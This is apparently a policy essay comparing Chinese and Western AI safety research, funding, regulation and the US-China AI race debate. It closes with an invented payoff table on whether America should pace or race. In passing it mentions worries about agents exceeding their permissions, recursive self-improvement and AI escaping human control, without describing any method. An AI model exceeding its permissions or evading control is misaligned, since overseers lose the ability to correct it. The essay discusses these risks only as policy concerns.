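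Open models benefit research because independent researchers can stress-test them directly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. The article also cites a warning in the International AI Safety Report that future open releases will probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks.

Officials and researchers in China often reply that the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so they expect people to use such a model through a business that a government can regulate. This is a fair point about a distressed teenager, but a criminal group can rent a data centre and run the model itself. The difficulty of running these models also weakens the case for openness, because a university that can't afford to run a model can't study it properly.

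If a developer could isolate and remove a model's dangerous abilities before release, such as its knowledge of pathogens, and nobody could cheaply train them back in, the release would be safer and researchers would still have nearly everything they need. Until such a method works, a developer has to decide whether the benefits justify a release that it can't reverse.

Beijing has accepted this risk so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not find the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change their minds. Based on China's conduct during COVID-19, she expects Beijing would then close itself off rather than share what had happened. That would be the worst outcome for safety research, because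 the dangerous copies would still be circulating and foreign researchers would know less about them.

### How AGI safety research began in the West

Western research on controlling AGI began outside product companies, with a small number of people who expected AGI decades before most computer scientists did. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, thinks the people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society that lives alongside superintelligent machines. He calls this "sort of a hot take", but it would help explain why they took AGI seriously when there was so little evidence for it.

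A few wealthy donors also funded these people for years, although their idea was unpopular, and American law let almost anyone set up a non-profit to pursue it. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supported independent institutes, and later there were enough jobs to make AI safety a career. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The community that started research on the dangers of AGI therefore also helped to build a company that is trying to create it, which complicates matters for anyone who wants safety research without a race to build AGI.

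China has had early believers, such as Huang Tiejun, but they had no independent movement around them. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a post by a pseudonymous Chinese member of LessWrong, described a field that barely existed. Lao Mein knew of one group doing technical alignment work, which its founder was funding himself. The post is out of date, and commenters complained that it had almost no sources, but its account of colleagues' reactions still seems relevant. When Lao Mein brought up AI risk at work, colleagues usually found it interesting and said they would consider switching jobs if somebody paid well for it.

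ChinaTalk found much the same in 2026. Its writer met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, but apart from poorly funded doctorates and a handful of posts, it was "more of a hobby". China has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion, and one or two of them could finance the whole field.

Donations for AI safety research are scarce partly for legal reasons. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. These rules are much harder on a group worried about superintelligence than on a donor who wants to build a school, because the group would need approval for an idea that most people find strange. Some companies have tried to make up for the shortage of donations by selling safety as a service, but customers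 are more willing to pay to protect a chatbot than to study a danger that may be ten years away.

In China, universities have taken the place of non-profits in AI safety, offering salaries and students. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* thinks they took up the subject faster than American universities did. Chinese universities also reward some caution. The host asked a professor who had published a good deal on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch. They didn't, and the professor seemed curious that Americans would. The professor's colleagues also didn't read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence, which the professor considered too political.

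In July 2026 Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub, where speakers said they wanted to match two Western institutions, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. They plan to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. But some people in China reportedly see AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, and that suspicion is harder to ignore at a leading state university than it would be at a Californian non-profit.

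### Where research and norms will probably develop

Most Chinese research on severe risks will probably keep coming from universities and from state-backed laboratories such as the one in Shanghai. It will cover subjects that an institution can justify to a funder: agents that exceed their permissions, robots, cyberattacks, and ways to test models. More speculative work, such as research on whether a system much smarter than people could be honest with them, is likely to stay mainly in the United States and Britain as long as private donors pay for it. Because so many open models are Chinese, foreign researchers may still do much of their work on Chinese systems.

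This forecast depends more on funding than on whether China wants AGI. Funding from one determined billionaire or a large state programme could change it within a few years.

American companies wrote their own frontier safety policies, while Chinese companies have mostly waited for the government to act. A new standards group on AI safety will give several official bodies a say. Zhou Bowen chairs it, and the vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, an institute under the public security ministry, and two other official bodies, according to AI Safety in China. At its first meeting in March 2026, Zhou asked the members to anticipate frontier risks. Days later, TC260 listed agents, guardrails and services that imitate people among its priorities for the year.

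Frontier risks will compete for attention with the older concerns of police and censors. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Graylin writes that contacts close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He thinks proposals about loss of control will gain little support, but that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has a better chance. In the same collection, Paul Triolo is more hopeful and says China has largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. TC260's latest framework gives his view some support. Mint reports that it warns AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and raises the question of whether this could exceed human control.

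A system that relies on official standards will probably be slow to act on a danger that officials consider remote. But when officials are convinced of the danger, they can regulate every company at once. In 2023 regulators kept Chinese chatbots off the market for about six months while they wrote the rules, which no American company could do to its competitors through a voluntary policy.

The two sets of norms may still overlap on testing. Zhou wants countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, and Graylin heard a similar proposal at a session on AGI in Shanghai that also included a shared vocabulary for accidents. Laboratories in both countries could agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a virus, even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

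### Is China in the race?

In American politics, Chinese aims matter mostly because of an argument that Thompson often hears:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't.
4. So America can't slow down.

The stakes look highest to people who expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner took this view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought that the first country to get superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that if China were first, the result could be a stable global totalitarian regime.

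In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argue that the United States and China are not in a race to AGI. They say that most of Beijing's influential advisers don't expect AGI soon, that its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of an enormous state project to build it. They say American companies are racing each other, and use the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for more power plants, access to copyrighted material and freedom from state regulation. They add that talk of a race with China makes international cooperation harder, and that China strongly wants to cooperate on risks.

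American companies have promoted the story of an AI race with China. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang's motives are a reason to check what he says about China, but they don't show whether it is true, because a company can profit from a true claim.

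Some argue that Chinese aims have changed, or that outsiders understated them. Thompson thinks the old confidence that China doesn't believe in AGI is weakening. He cites Liang's leaked remarks to investors and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without people. jacquesthibs adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, described the Chinese AI community in 2025 as less concerned with AGI timelines or self-improvement than with practical uses.

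Most of the new evidence is about companies, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's best evidence is about the government, so the two could be consistent. DeepSeek could be trying as hard as it can to build AGI while the State Council focuses on applications such as household robots. American laboratories would then have real Chinese competitors but would not face a national crash programme, which makes a large difference to how fast China could advance.

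Beijing's opposition to slowing AI development is consistent with aiming at either AGI or applications. When Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers pace frontier development, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. A government racing to AGI would reject a slowdown, but so would one that wants AI in every factory and suspects the proposal is a trick to hold it back. Schaefer's explanation is that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

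Others think it doesn't matter whether China is aiming for AGI. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety either way, and wants narrow talks combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls.

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian suspects there isn't one. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to feel that China is catching up. "Get ahead first" can therefore justify postponing a slowdown forever.

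### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on China's aims. Suppose the United States can pace its AI development or race, and China either pursues applications or races to AGI. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China pursues applications | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 10 | 2 |
| United States races | 7 | 4 |

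Let *p* be the probability that China races. The average result of pacing is 10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*, or 10 − 8*p*. For racing it is 7 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*, or 7 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so pacing is better if China is less than 60% likely to race.

There is a quicker way to find the threshold. If China pursues applications, pacing gains 3 points over racing. If China races, pacing costs 2 points. The threshold is the gain divided by the gain plus the cost, 3 ÷ (3 + 2). Changing the payoffs moves it a long way:

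| Assumption | Gain from pacing if China pursues applications | Cost of pacing if China races | Pace if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Falling behind is a disaster (2 becomes −8) | 3 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Pacing costs little against a racing China (2 becomes 3.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Racing is more dangerous (7 becomes 5, and 4 becomes 3) | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Racing against a China focused on applications is almost as good (7 becomes 9) | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

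Aschenbrenner's view belongs in the second row. It implies that America should race even if China probably isn't racing, because a 25% chance that it is would be enough. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts the premise. He told Thompson that nuclear security experts find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disable another's nuclear forces. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is closer to the third row. It argues that safety measures cost too little to decide the race. People who agree about whether China is racing can therefore still disagree about what America should do.

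The table also shows when research on Chinese aims is useful. With the original numbers, the decision should change if evidence moves *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, but not if it moves *p* from 0.1 to 0.3.

Sheehan thinks the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The example is different because the United States would rather pace if China isn't racing. Changing the 7 to an 11 would remove that preference and make racing better at every value of *p*. Learning more about Chinese aims then couldn't justify pacing, and only an agreement that each side could check and enforce would help.

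The calculation's most serious fault is probably that it ignores China's response, since Chinese leaders and companies watch what the United States does. Suppose China is 70% likely to race if the United States races but only 50% likely if it paces. Racing then yields 4.9 on average and pacing yields 6, so pacing is better, though someone who took the 70% as fixed would have chosen to race. The effect could also go the other way. If China saw American restraint as an opening, and was 50% likely to race if the United States raced but 80% likely if it paced, pacing would yield 3.6 and racing 5.5.

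If Chinese laboratories learn from American research and train on answers from American AI models, an American sprint also speeds up Chinese progress a few months later. The model also leaves out Amodei's middle course, in which the United States slows down by less than its lead and speeds up again if China gets close.

Finally, the United States isn't a single decision-maker. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that American companies are racing each other, those companies would not slow down just because they were certain that China wanted only applications. Anthropic would still have to worry about what OpenAI would do while Anthropic slowed down.
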